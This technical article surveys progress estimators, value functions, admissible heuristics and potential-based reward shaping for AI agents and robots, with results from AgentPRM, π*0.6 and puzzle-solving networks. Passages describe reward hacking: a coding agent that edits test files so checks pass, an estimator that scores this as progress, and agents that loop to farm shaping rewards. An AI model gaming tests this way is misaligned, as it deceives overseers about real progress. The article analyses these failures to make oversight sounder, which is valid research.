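The developers set β to 1. The second term adds no new information about the task, since a model with perfect promise scores would also have perfect differences, but it changes which errors are penalized most. It equals (e_t − e_{t−1})², where e_t is the error M_t − Q̂_t. If two neighbouring scores are both 0.1 too high, the second term is zero. If one is 0.1 too high and the next is 0.1 too low, it is 0.04. The first term is 0.005 for each step in both cases. Planning theory supports penalizing unequal errors, because they make a worse state look better than its neighbour. However, the penalty only compares steps within the same recorded run, so it doesn't directly compare the alternatives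 the agent could have chosen. Performance fell when the developers removed this term.

Their example is an agent that must log in before it can post a comment on a web page, so it has to leave the page it needs and come back. They use this to argue that promise alone makes an agent exploit familiar options and explore too little. The example is a good objection to measuring how closely the current page resembles the final one, but a correct Q does not have this problem. Suppose an agent succeeds 30% of the time from the comment page and 60% of the time once it has opened the login page. Opening the login page raises Q by 0.3, so the action scores well on both promise and progress. If the agent usually gets lost in the login form and succeeds only 10% of the time from there, opening the login page lowers Q by 0.2. The estimate correctly describes that agent's prospects, but it discourages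 the action the agent needs to learn.

For its labels, *AgentPRM* starts from the score before each action and adds the later changes in score, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ per step:

Q̂_t = M_{t−1} + Σ (γλ)^k δ_{t+k}, where δ_t = r_t + γM_t − M_{t−1}.

The final step's label is the true outcome. The setting λ = 0.95 balances the noise of real outcomes against the bias of the model's own scores. Without discounting, the outcome has a weight of about 0.36 in the label of a step 20 actions earlier. At 64 actions, its weight would be about 0.04, and nearly all of the label would come from the model's own scores. The developers' tasks had at most 20 turns, so their results do not show how well the method works on much longer ones.

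They tested it in WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million products; BabyAI, where an agent moves through a grid and handles objects; and TextCraft, where the agent makes items from Minecraft recipes. The estimator guided a search that kept the eight best partial attempts at each step and tried eight actions from each. The table gives the results for an agent with 3 billion parameters.

| Test | Agent without search | Search with outcome reward model | Search with promise only | Search with *AgentPRM* |
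|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, success rate | 46.0% | 57.0% | 54.5% | 76.0% |
| BabyAI, average reward × 100 | 67.4 | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| TextCraft, success rate | 29.8% | 43.3% | 44.3% | 56.7% |

The promise-only model learned from a cruder label, the final reward of the run, which was assigned to every step. *AgentPRM*'s advantage is large in WebShop and TextCraft and negligible in BabyAI. In WebShop, widening the search from four attempts and four actions to eight of each lowered the promise-only model's success rate from 59.0% to 54.5% and raised *AgentPRM*'s from 72.5% to 76.0%. Each test had 100 tasks or fewer, so a success rate of 76% has a standard error of about four points.

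The developers also compared their labels with labels made by sampling continuations, which took 1.9 times as many tokens in WebShop and 2.8 times as many in BabyAI. With the wider search, the sampled labels led to 70.5% success in WebShop, and the developers' own labels led to 76.0%. They describe the sampling method as using the "any continuation succeeded" label, so some of the difference may come from that crude rule rather than from sampling itself. They also trained agents by reinforcement learning in BabyAI and TextCraft, and the agents improved more steadily than with the other reward models. The only reward was the estimator's score at the last step, so this experiment did not test whether its scores for earlier steps are safe to reward.

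*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* derives a similar measure of progress without training an estimator. It compares an agent after reinforcement learning with a reference policy, typically the same model before that training. If training penalises the agent for departing from the reference, and β now denotes the strength of that penalty, then in theory the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each action by a factor proportional to exp(A/β), where A is the action's advantage. Multiplying the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities by β therefore gives the advantage, up to a constant for each state. This method requires no repeated attempts, but its results reflect whatever the original training rewarded, including mistakes.

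### Steps to success with a penalty for failure

The robot model π\*0.6 combines time and the chance of success in one number. Amin and colleagues give each step before the last a reward of −1. The last step earns 0 if the run succeeds and −C if it fails, where C is a large constant. The value of a state is therefore

V(s) = −(expected steps until the run ends) − C × (chance of failure).

If the failure penalty C is 100, a robot that is certain to succeed in 30 steps has a value of −30. A second robot, whose runs all end after 10 steps but succeed only 80% of the time, has the same value, because −10 − 0.2 × 100 = −30. An overseer who sees only the value cannot tell the two robots apart, although only the second may need help.

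The penalty determines how much failure risk counts relative to delay. At C = 100, one extra percentage point of failure risk counts as much as one extra step. At C = 1,000, the risky robot's value would fall to −210, while the safe one's would stay at −30. Because the scores are scaled by each task's longest run, the same score represents different numbers of steps in different tasks.

Their network predicts a probability for each of 201 ranges of outcome, then averages them into one value. Before averaging, the first robot has all its probability at −30, while the second has 80% at −10 and 20% at −110. A monitor could show the risk by displaying this distribution, which the network already computes.

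To improve the robot, the developers calculate each action's advantage by adding the rewards over the next 50 steps to the predicted value at the end of those steps, then subtracting the current predicted value. They mark an action as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold, which they usually set so that about 40% of the robot's own attempts qualify. The policy trains on all the actions with their marks, and during deployment it is instructed to act as if the mark were positive. Training on the robot's own attempts more than doubled the number of successful espresso and varied-laundry tasks per hour and roughly halved the failures.

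The value function learns from a mixture of human demonstrations, runs by earlier policies and runs in which an operator stepped in. If an operator rescues a run and it then counts as a success, the label for the robot's earlier mistake reflects the operator's help, so the estimate would be too optimistic for a robot working alone. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) uses the same training method but ends the robot's run where the human took over and labels it a failure. In its test of plugging in an Ethernet cable, however, a method with no value function did better on the same data. That method trained the policy directly on pairs of robot mistakes and human corrections, and reached 70% success in 30 trials.

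To separate failure from delay, *ViVa* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels each moment of a run with the fraction of time remaining, and adds 1 throughout failed runs. Labels therefore fall between 0 and 1 for successful runs and between 1 and 2 for failed runs. This distinguishes success from failure in finished recordings, but an average prediction remains ambiguous. For example, the expected label is 0.8 both for a certain success with 80% of the time remaining and for a run with 10% of the time remaining and a 70% chance of failure.

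Their experiments also show that agreement with the clock is weak evidence of quality, because a score can follow the general rise of a run and still miss the milestones and errors an overseer needs to know about. They trained a value model of the π\*0.6 type and tested it on 50 new runs of each task. In shirt folding, its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the time-based measure of progress, but they moved in the right direction at only 41% of milestones and 50% of errors. Their own model, adapted from a video generator, reached 99% and 100%. In box packing, the π\*0.6-type model had the higher correlation (0.95 against 0.87) but detected fewer errors (51% against 61%).

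### Comparisons and direct questions

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts went better than to give either a percentage. Developers can turn such comparisons into a score f by assuming that

P(a is judged better than b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(f(a) − f(b)))

and choosing f to make the recorded judgements as likely as possible. Only differences matter in this formula, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. The scores can rank attempts, but they provide no natural threshold for "half finished" or "failing". If ten attempts have all reached dead ends, one of them still ranks first. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* adds that the method assumes a single consistent score can represent all the judgements. Robometer, a reward model for robots, trains on comparisons together with labels for progress and success.

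Some models compare the situation before and after each action and predict the change in progress. Adding up these predictions gives an estimate of total progress, but it also adds up their errors. If a model overestimates each of 100 changes by half a percentage point, the total will be 50 percentage points too high.

The quickest approach is to ask a general model that nobody has trained for the purpose. As *ARS* (2026) describes, GVL shows a vision-language model the frames of a video in shuffled order and asks for a number for each, while TOPReward uses the probability of its answer to a question about completion. The second score is simply

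y = P("true" | video, "is the task complete?").

This probability depends on the wording of the question and on what the model learned elsewhere, and nothing ties it to the robot's chance of success. Lv and colleagues found that GVL's correlation with progress was 0.28 for shirts and slightly negative for their other two tasks. TOPReward's correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.50. Results in text are more encouraging. *World Potential Model* (2026) reports that untuned models recovered much of the real progress in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, which are text simulations of household tasks and science experiments. This may be because a written observation states what has changed, while a video model has to detect it from images.

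The prompt itself can bias the estimates. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) has an agent look back over a finished shopping task and estimate how complete it was at each step. Under the instructions, the estimates should start near 0, finish near 100 if the task succeeded, and "should generally be non-decreasing". An agent that follows these instructions will tend to hide setbacks, as clock-based estimates do. In *ARS*, by contrast, the model first builds a timeline of events and checks them against the video, then draws a progress curve that can fall when the robot undoes its work.

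### One policy and one goal test

Most of these labels describe the prospects of the agent or person that produced the data. An estimator trained on a weak agent may therefore give a very low score to a state that a better agent could handle, and one trained on expert demonstrations may overestimate a beginner's chances. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so the estimates go out of date as the agent improves. After each round of data collection, Amin and colleagues retrain their value function for the new version of the robot. According to *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), Setlur and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2024, which rewards a step partly for how much it improves the chances of a separate reference policy. An agent can therefore get credit for a useful step that it cannot yet exploit itself.

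The labels also depend on what counts as success. For a policy π and a goal test G, an estimator trained on outcomes learns

V(s) = P(π, starting from s, passes G).

In one experiment with π\*0.6, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if its collar was centred and facing up. The existing policy often failed this test. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot passed 97% of the time. If the test had ignored the collar, an estimator trained with it would have rated a shirt with its collar face down as finished, which would be correct under that test.

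If an agent can game the test, the estimator learns to measure how close the agent is to passing it by any means. Suppose a coding agent has to make a program pass its tests and can edit the test files. Once the agent finds the right file to edit, its chance of passing rises sharply, although the program is no closer to working. Even a perfectly trained estimator would report that rise as progress, and more data of the same kind would only increase its confidence in that estimate.

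Labels that use the best continuation make this worse. Suppose an agent has reached a state from which it cannot repair the program, but 10% of its continuations pass by altering the tests. Averaging over continuations gives the state a label of 0.1, which is still low. With 16 continuations, the "any continuation succeeded" rule labels the state 1 about 81% of the time, and a search tree that includes one of the cheating branches gives the state full value. Human raters, such as those who judged π\*0.6's runs, can catch some cheating that an automatic test misses, but the estimator then learns how far the agent is from satisfying the raters.

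## Training estimators to meet the planning conditions

An estimator trained on outcomes can overestimate or underestimate the remaining distance. A\* requires an estimator that never overestimates it, while an overseer needs one that never underestimates it. Researchers have trained estimators to err in one chosen direction, mostly for puzzles, where every move has a known effect and a program can often compute exact distances to check the estimates.

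### Penalising overestimates

In *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025) trained small neural networks to replace *pattern databases*, which are tables of exact distances for a simplified puzzle. One simplification of the Rubik's Cube keeps only the eight corner pieces, which leaves about 88 million states. Solving the corners never takes more moves than solving the whole cube, so the table's distances are admissible for the full puzzle.

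The network treats each possible distance k as a category and gives it a probability p_k. If the table's distance for a state is D, the loss is

−log[Σ (k/D)^β p_k] − η log p_D,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to D. Suppose D is 8 and β is 1. Probability assigned to 8 counts in full towards the sum, probability assigned to 4 counts half, and probability assigned to 9 or more counts for nothing. A smaller β makes underestimates cheaper, and the second term, with its small weight η, pulls the network towards the exact answer.

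The table compares this loss with ordinary training, which penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, and with a compressed pattern database of about the same size as the network. The compressed database groups entries and keeps only the lowest distance in each group, so it never overestimates.

| Pieces kept | Exact average distance | Ordinary loss: average estimate (share too high) | One-sided loss: average estimate (share too high) | Compressed database: average estimate |
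|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 corners | 8.76 | 8.76 (0.2%) | 8.76 (0.00003%) | 6.84 |
| 7 edges | 8.51 | 8.44 (1.4%) | 7.45 (0.002%) | 6.83 |
| 6 edges | 7.65 | 7.46 (9%) | 6.92 (0.009%) | 6.68 |

The one-sided loss made overestimates at least 700 times rarer but did not eliminate them. The remaining overestimates correspond to about 26 states for the corners and about 10,000 for the seven edges. For the edges, the loss also lowered the average estimate, which gives a search less guidance. The estimates were still higher than the compressed database's, and a search using the corner network generated fewer than half as many states as one using the database.

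A few overestimates need not do much harm. Futuhi and Sturtevant prove that if A\* may reopen states, its solution costs at most

max [h(v) − h\*(v)]

more than the optimum, where the maximum is over the states v on an optimal path. If the worst overestimate on that path is two moves, the solution is at most two moves too long. The bound depends on the size of the largest error, which a low error rate does not limit.

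These networks had an unusually easy task. Every label was exact and training used the complete table, so the networks had to compress known answers. The developers could also check every state afterwards.

### How many solved tasks a guarantee needs

When nobody can check every state, the heuristic has to work on tasks outside its training data. *Sample Complexity of Learning Heuristic Functions for Greedy-Best-First and A\* Search* (Sakaue and Oki, 2022) proves the first bounds on how many training tasks this requires. It assumes that tasks are drawn independently from one distribution and share the same goal and the same n states. The heuristic can assign any number to each state.

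The bounds depend on how freely a heuristic can fit individual tasks. The *pseudo-dimension* measures this as the largest number of tasks, N, on which some choice of heuristic can produce every combination of good and bad results. The number of training tasks that guarantees similar average performance on new tasks grows roughly in proportion to it. A greedy search uses only the order of the states, and n states have n! possible orders. Producing all 2^N combinations requires at least 2^N different orders, so N is at most about n log n. For A\*, the upper bound is of order n² log n in general, and n log n if move costs are whole numbers of limited size.

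Sakaue and Oki also show that the pseudo-dimension is at least of order n. They construct n − 4 tasks, each with a two-step route and a three-step route, and show how to set the heuristic so that the search takes the longer route in any chosen subset. So even if the search takes the shorter route in all but one of these tasks, it could take either route in the last.

For the full Rubik's Cube, n is about 4.3 × 10¹⁹. Futuhi and Sturtevant reduce the bound to order m log n for a heuristic learned from a simplified puzzle with m states. They also prove a bound for neural networks, which depends mainly on the number of layers and parameters. But an estimator built on a language model can have billions of parameters, and the bound would then require at least billions of solved tasks. All these results concern average performance, which can be good even if the scores for a few rare states are very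 wrong.

### Subtracting a safety margin

Sahay (2026), in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, trains a network without a table of exact distances. The network learns backwards from the solved state, as DeepCubeA does, but with labels lowered by 0.1. The loss is the squared error, multiplied by 100 if the estimate is above the label, so an overestimate of 1 costs as much as an underestimate of 10. After training, Sahay subtracts an offset δ from every estimate:

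h_cal(s) = max[h₀(s), h(s) − δ].

Here h₀ is a simple heuristic known to be admissible, such as zero. If δ is at least the largest overestimate at any state, h_cal is admissible everywhere.

Nobody can find the worst overestimate in a large puzzle, so Sahay estimates it from 10,000 positions made by scrambling a solved puzzle. The offset is the largest amount by which the network's estimate exceeds d, the number of scrambling moves. This offset can be too small because the true distance may be less than d, though Sahay gives that as the reason for calling it conservative. Suppose ten scrambling moves leave a cube six moves from solved, and the network estimates eight. The network overestimates by two, but eight is less than ten, so this position doesn't raise the offset.

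With true distances, δ could be set to the largest overestimate among N randomly drawn states. The overestimate for another state drawn the same way would then exceed δ with probability at most 1/(N + 1), or about one in 10,000 here. This bound might not hold for the states a search program or an agent visits, because those are not drawn at random.

Sahay could check every state of a small version of Lights Out, a puzzle with nine lights and 512 states. The cautious network made no overestimates, even without the offset. A network with ordinary training overestimated 13.5% of the states, even though none of its overestimates had appeared in a test on scrambled positions. On the 8-puzzle, which has eight sliding tiles, 8.2% of estimates were still too high with the lowered labels alone. The asymmetric loss reduced this to 2%, and the offset removed the rest. For the 2×2 Rubik's Cube, Sahay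 compared the estimates only with scramble depth, and this comparison cannot confirm that they are admissible. The cautious network also slowed the search, which solved 58% of cubes within a limit of 1,000 states, compared with 74% using the ordinary network.

Subtracting the offset cannot make an inconsistent heuristic consistent, because consistency limits the difference between neighbouring estimates, and subtracting the same number from both leaves that difference unchanged. A\* still reopened no states in any of Sahay's tests, so inconsistency caused no repeated work on these small puzzles. Some moves may nevertheless have violated consistency, because A\* reopens a state only if it first reached that state by a longer route.

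An overseer could reverse the method and add an offset so that no estimate is too low. In the three-block puzzle, the count of unmet goal relations is never more than 3 below the true distance, so adding 3 is enough. The tower with B on C on A then scores 4, which is correct. But the three loose blocks score 5, so an agent would still prefer the tower. If glue on block B makes the tower a dead end, no finite offset is large enough.

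### Distances that obey the triangle inequality

Developers can build a condition on neighbouring states into the network itself. Some networks estimate a distance d(x, y) between any two states and guarantee that it is a *quasimetric*. This means that d is never negative, that the distance from a state to itself is zero, and that

d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z).

This last condition is the triangle inequality. Unlike an ordinary distance, a quasimetric can differ by direction, which suits tasks where breaking something is easier than repairing it.

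Now let x be the current state s, y the next state s′ and z the goal g, and write h(s) for d(s, g). The triangle inequality becomes

h(s) ≤ d(s, s′) + h(s′).

If d(s, s′) never exceeds the cost of the move, this is the consistency condition from planning.

*Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) uses such a network in its method, Multistep Quasimetric Estimation. The network turns each state into a list of numbers. The distance between two states combines the ordinary length of the difference between their lists with a term that counts only positive differences. Both parts obey the triangle inequality whatever the numbers are, so training cannot break it.

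The method learns from recorded runs. It picks a waypoint w that the run reached k steps after state s and trains the estimate at s towards

k log(1/γ) + d(w, g),

where γ is the discount per step and log(1/γ) is the length of one step in the network's units. Training only pulls the estimates towards these targets, so single-step distances may still exceed the cost of a step, and consistency holds only approximately.

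An earlier method enforces the limit on single steps more directly. In *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) push all states as far apart as possible while keeping the distance across each recorded step at or below its cost. They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain limits the distance between them. In theory, the method recovers the exact cost-to-go if every action has a fixed result and the data cover the environment well enough. The estimates are too low if training does not push the states far enough apart, and they can be too high if the recordings miss a short route.

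The triangle inequality makes the estimates consistent with one another, but they can still all be wrong. For example, a network that assigns zero to every pair of states satisfies the inequality.

Zheng and colleagues showed this experimentally. Their method reached a 36.3% success rate across 95 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. Three other methods with quasimetric networks, including the one from Wang and colleagues, reached between 8.7% and 13.0%, and a method without a quasimetric reached 18.7%. In one large maze, their method succeeded 26.5% of the time, but a version whose waypoints were all one step ahead never succeeded, even though the triangle inequality held in both versions.

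The learned distances also looked different when plotted on a map of a maze. Those from one of the older quasimetric methods resembled straight-line distance, which obeys the triangle inequality but ignores walls. A spot just across a wall from the goal looks close even if the route around is long.

Consistency is an even weaker safeguard when training only encourages it. In *Learning Heuristics for A\**, Numeroso, Bacciu and Veličković (2022) trained an estimator on graphs, which are networks of connected nodes, and penalized it whenever its score changed along a connection by more than the connection's cost. The training graphs had 16 nodes and the test graphs had up to 256. At the largest size, more than 99% of connections met the condition. Routes on sparse graphs were almost optimal, but those on dense graphs cost 53% more than the best route, and those on very dense graphs 74% more.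 A dense graph of this size has more than 11,000 connections, so even 99.5% compliance leaves over 50 violations. Sakaue and Oki, extending a 2014 result, show that the extra cost of A\*'s solution is at most the sum of the violations along an optimal route. The percentage of connections that comply does not limit how large those violations are or where they occur.

### Pessimism on purpose

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, want a pessimistic heuristic. Their heuristic h estimates V\*, the highest expected reward that any policy could achieve from a state, and it is pessimistic if it never exceeds V\*. They point out that this is the reverse of admissibility, since underestimating distance corresponds to overestimating value.

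They use the heuristic to shorten the period over which an agent must learn the consequences of its actions. With a discount of γ per step, an agent effectively looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. The method replaces the reward r and the discount with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1 − λ)γ E[h(s′)] and γ̃ = λγ,

where E denotes the expected value and λ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the agent looks about nine steps ahead instead of 100, and the heuristic stands in for the later rewards. If h equals V\*, this change leaves the best policy the same. At λ = 0 the agent considers only the immediate reward and the heuristic's score for the next state, and at λ = 1 it faces the original task. Cheng and colleagues raise λ towards 1 during training, so a bad heuristic gradually loses its influence.

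They also prove a bound on the harm from a wrong heuristic. Scores that are too low matter in the states that the best policy would visit. Scores that are too high matter in the states that the agent actually visits, which are harder to predict because they change as it learns. A heuristic avoids this second kind of harm if it is *improvable*:

max over actions of {r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)]} ≥ h(s).

This means some action must be good enough to justify the current score. Repeating the argument from state to state shows that h never exceeds V\*.

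Improvability is easier to compare with consistency when written in terms of distance. Let D(s) be the estimated number of steps left, undiscounted. Improvability requires that at least one move lowers D by 1 or more, while consistency requires that no move lowers it by more than 1.

Suppose that moves are deterministic, D is never negative, and only the goal scores zero. If D is improvable, an agent that always moves to the next state with the lowest D lowers it by at least 1 each time, so it reaches the goal from state s within D(s) moves. Therefore D(s) is never less than the true distance, there are no local minima, and a dead end cannot have a finite score. The count of unmet relations in the block puzzle is consistent but not improvable, because the only move from the tower B on C on A raises the count from 1 to 2.

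Unlike admissibility, improvability therefore rules out estimates that wrongly place a state close to the goal. It is also harder to test than consistency. A single recorded step can disprove consistency if the estimate falls too much, but disproving improvability at a state requires showing that every available action fails to meet the condition. Cheng and colleagues prove that some existing algorithms for learning from recorded data produce improvable heuristics. These algorithms assign low values where the data give too little support.

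Their main experiments tested the shorter horizon more than the pessimism. In a simulated robot-arm task with a sparse reward, a handwritten heuristic based on the distance between the hand and its target made learning much faster. In four other robot simulations, the heuristic came from ordinary predictions of recorded rewards, with no deliberate pessimism. Learning was generally faster, but the gain was small in one task, and in another the agent may have settled on a worse policy.

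### Web and coding tasks

For tasks such as repairing software or booking a flight, neither the agent nor its overseer has a table of exact distances to the goal. Recorded runs can show that an estimate was too high, but not that it was too low. If a successful run finished ten steps after some state, the true distance from that state was at most ten, so an estimate of fifteen was too high. An estimate of two could still be correct, because the run might have missed a shortcut. A failed run does not rule out a short route either, because another attempt might have succeeded. Showing that an estimate is too low requires proof that no route that short exists, which is rarely possible without a complete description of what each action does.

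The chance that a particular agent will succeed is easier to check, because developers can run the agent again from the same state if they can restore it. But an asymmetric loss behaves differently when the labels are random outcomes. Suppose an estimator learns from results of 1 and 0, with a hundredfold penalty on scores that are too high, as in Sahay's method but applied to success instead of distance. If the true chance of success is p, the score with the lowest expected loss is

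p / [p + 100(1 − p)].

This gives about 8% for a state with a 90% chance of success and about 50% for one with a 99% chance. The order of the states is correct, but an overseer would see most healthy runs as likely failures.

A better method is to estimate the uncertainty separately. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) does this for models that score partial solutions to mathematics problems. The method learns to predict a range of plausible success rates from the score and the model's internal activity, and an overseer can choose how cautious a lower limit to use. If a 10% limit is well calibrated, the true success rate will fall below it in one case out of ten. The method substantially improved calibration for models that already ranked solutions reliably, including on competition problems harder than the training data. Because the limit is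 probabilistic, it could still seriously overestimate the success rate in any particular state.

Without such correction, these models tend to overestimate the chance of success, which is the dangerous direction. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that they did so consistently, and that the errors grew when a weaker language model wrote the solutions or the problems were harder. Calibration brought the average error close to zero, but an average near zero still leaves some scores too high. An offset measured with a strong agent on familiar tasks would therefore be too small for a weaker agent on harder ones.

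On a web or coding task, developers can still look for drops in the estimate that violate consistency, because this doesn't require knowing the true distances. But this test doesn't catch gradual errors or the mistaken first move in the block puzzle, which lowers the count by exactly 1. To look for violations of improvability, developers could copy a software environment and try several actions from the same state. If none lowers the estimate, the state may be a trap, or the developers may not have tried the right action.

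## Paying an agent for estimated progress

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for riding towards the goal but not penalising it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point, 20 to 50 metres in radius, because part of every circle led towards the goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, uses this case to introduce a theorem on how to prevent such behaviour.

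A progress estimator scores states, but training requires a reward for each action. Developers have to convert the scores into rewards, and two ways of doing this can teach an agent opposite behaviour from the same scores.

### Three rewards from one count

In the three-block puzzle, the count of unmet goal relations is 2 at the start, 1 in the bad tower (B on C on A) and 0 at the goal. Suppose the agent has 20 steps and may wait instead of moving. The run ends early if the agent builds the goal tower, and there is no bonus for success. The table shows the total reward for three strategies.

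| Reward at each step | Shortest solution | Moving B on and off C | Moving B onto C, then waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the count: +1 for a fall, −1 for a rise | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Improvements only: +1 for a fall, nothing for a rise | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Level: 1 − count/2 | 1.5 | 5 | 10 |

Under the first scheme, the agent gains 1 point when it puts B on C and loses 1 when it takes B off, so repeating the two moves earns nothing. The second scheme has no penalty, which is the same mistake as in the bicycle example. The agent earns 1 point every second move by looping until the run ends, for a total of 10. It could also loop for 16 moves and then solve the puzzle for the same total, but it would earn 8 fewer points by solving the puzzle promptly.

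The third scheme rewards the level of the score instead of its change. The bad tower counts as half complete, so an agent that stays there earns 0.5 at each of 20 steps, for a total of 10. The shortest solution earns 0, 0.5 and 1 before the run ends, for a total of 1.5. If the rewards continued until step 20, the shortest solution would earn 18.5 and be the best strategy. Rewarding the level therefore discourages the agent from completing the task when completion ends the run. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* calls this approach direct reward shaping and contrasts it with rewarding improvement in the score from one state to the next.

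The first scheme is the best of the three, but an agent that stops in the bad tower still keeps 1 point. That is half of what it would get for solving the puzzle, even though it has moved further from the goal.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which extra rewards are safe to add. Let Φ be a function that assigns a number, called a *potential*, to every state. Let r be the task's own reward and γ the discount per step. *Potential-based shaping* changes the reward for a move from s to s′ to

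r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The same policies are optimal with this reward as with r alone, even if the potential Φ is inaccurate or chosen at random.

The proof adds up the extra rewards over a run. If the run passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, leaving only the first and last terms. The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because it does not choose where it starts. If the last term is zero, shaping lowers the total reward of every run by the same amount, so it cannot change which policy is best. Developers have to make the last term zero in runs that end. In a run that never ends, it approaches zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

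The original proof reaches the same result by comparing the actions available in a single state. Let Q\*(s, a) be the highest expected reward available after action a in state s. Shaping changes it to Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). This lowers the value of every action in s by the same amount, so the best action doesn't change. Klassen points out that shaping shifts the value of every policy in the same way, not only the best one. A policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is therefore nearly optimal without it.

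Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward, such as one given only for improvements, can make the best policy worse in some task unless the developer knows more about how the task works.

The guarantee has three conditions:

- **The potential depends only on the state and stays fixed.** The amounts cancel only if the agent loses the same potential on leaving a state as it gained on entering. Devlin and Kudenko relaxed this condition in 2012 and showed that the potential may change over time under mild conditions, but the amounts still have to match.
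- **The discount in the shaping term matches the one in training.** If a developer pays Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while the agent discounts later rewards, a gain now outweighs an equal loss one step later, and a loop can earn a small profit.
- **The potential is zero wherever a run stops.** This includes runs that stop because time has run out.

### Where a run stops

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows why the last condition matters. An agent chooses between two final states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. If the starting potential is zero, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ. For any γ above 10/99 (about 0.1), the agent prefers the state that gives no reward.

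Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final move, but this fails because the states just before the end can differ in potential in the same misleading way. The shaping reward on the final move must be −Φ(s_(N−1)), which cancels all the shaping reward the agent has gained. A state where one run times out may keep its usual potential in other runs that pass through it.

In the block puzzle, let Φ be the number of goal relations that hold, which is 0 at the start. An agent that stays in the bad tower gains 1 point and loses it at step 20. An agent that solves the puzzle gains 2 points and loses both when it finishes. Without a discount, every strategy earns a total of zero, so the count alone doesn't favor any of them. Only a bonus for real success can make one strategy better than another, which is why the theorem can hold for any potential.

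This protection also removes the partial credit that many developers want. GRPO gives each attempt a single reward and subtracts the group's average. All attempts at a task begin in the same state, so correct shaping changes every total by the same amount. Subtracting the average cancels that change, so the agent still learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

Some other methods credit each action only with the rewards that follow it. Shaping then subtracts Φ(s) from that credit, whichever action the agent took in s. This can reduce noise if Φ is close to the true value, but on average it does not favour any action. Shaping helps most when an algorithm learns from one or a few steps at a time, because a good potential provides early information that the algorithm would otherwise need many updates to learn.

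### What a wrong potential can still cost

The theorem covers which policy is best but doesn't address whether training will find it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows how shaping affects training in Q-learning. This algorithm stores an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After every move, it adjusts the estimate towards the reward plus the highest discounted estimate in the next state. Wiewiora proved that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s). The two learners also choose the same actions if their choices depend only on differences between estimates, as they do in nearly all common methods. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess that experience can correct.

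Suppose the puzzle has a penalty of 1 per move and no discount, so the learner is estimating how many moves remain. Its first guess is the count. It tries each of the three opening moves once, restarting each time, and fully replaces its old estimate after every move. It now estimates that solving the puzzle will take 2 moves if it starts by moving B onto C, one for the move itself plus a count of 1. Its estimate for each of the other two openings is 3. The puzzle actually takes 5 moves starting with B onto C and 3 starting with C to the table, so the learner prefers the worst opening. It enters the bad tower twice more before its estimate for that opening reaches 4 and it tries another.

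The correction is quick here because the trap contains only one state, but traps in a large task can be much bigger. Wiewiora notes that the time needed to reach the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial estimates of reward are too low, but grows only polynomially if they are too high and each action has a fixed result. Pessimistic heuristics, which Cheng and colleagues recommend for shortening an agent's horizon, can therefore be a bad starting point for exploration.

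An agent based on a neural network has further limits. It doesn't store a separate estimate for each state, it tries only a tiny fraction of the possible routes, and it stops training when the budget runs out. If it never tries moving C to the table, it cannot learn that the move is good, so it never finds the better policy, even though that policy still ranks higher under the theorem.

A potential equal to the highest achievable value, V\*, would make learning easy, because an agent could find the best action from the next reward alone. With the count as the potential, an agent in the puzzle has to look three steps ahead to see that moving C to the table leads to more reward than putting B on C.

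Ng and colleagues tested approximate potentials in a grid world where each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time. One potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another task, where the agent had to collect flags in order, the potential combined the number of flags collected with the estimated length of the whole task. Both potentials made learning substantially faster. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) caution that a potential can hurt training unless it is carefully designed for the task, and they propose a "bootstrapped" alternative that uses the agent's own value estimates.

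### PRM4RL: progress written as code

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, apply the theorem almost directly to simulated robots. Before training, their PRM4RL method asks the language model GPT-4o to write a short program. The program divides a task into subtasks such as "move to object" and "grasp object", works out which subtask the robot has reached, and calculates overall progress Φ. The robot's reward is

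γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + a bonus if s′ is a success.

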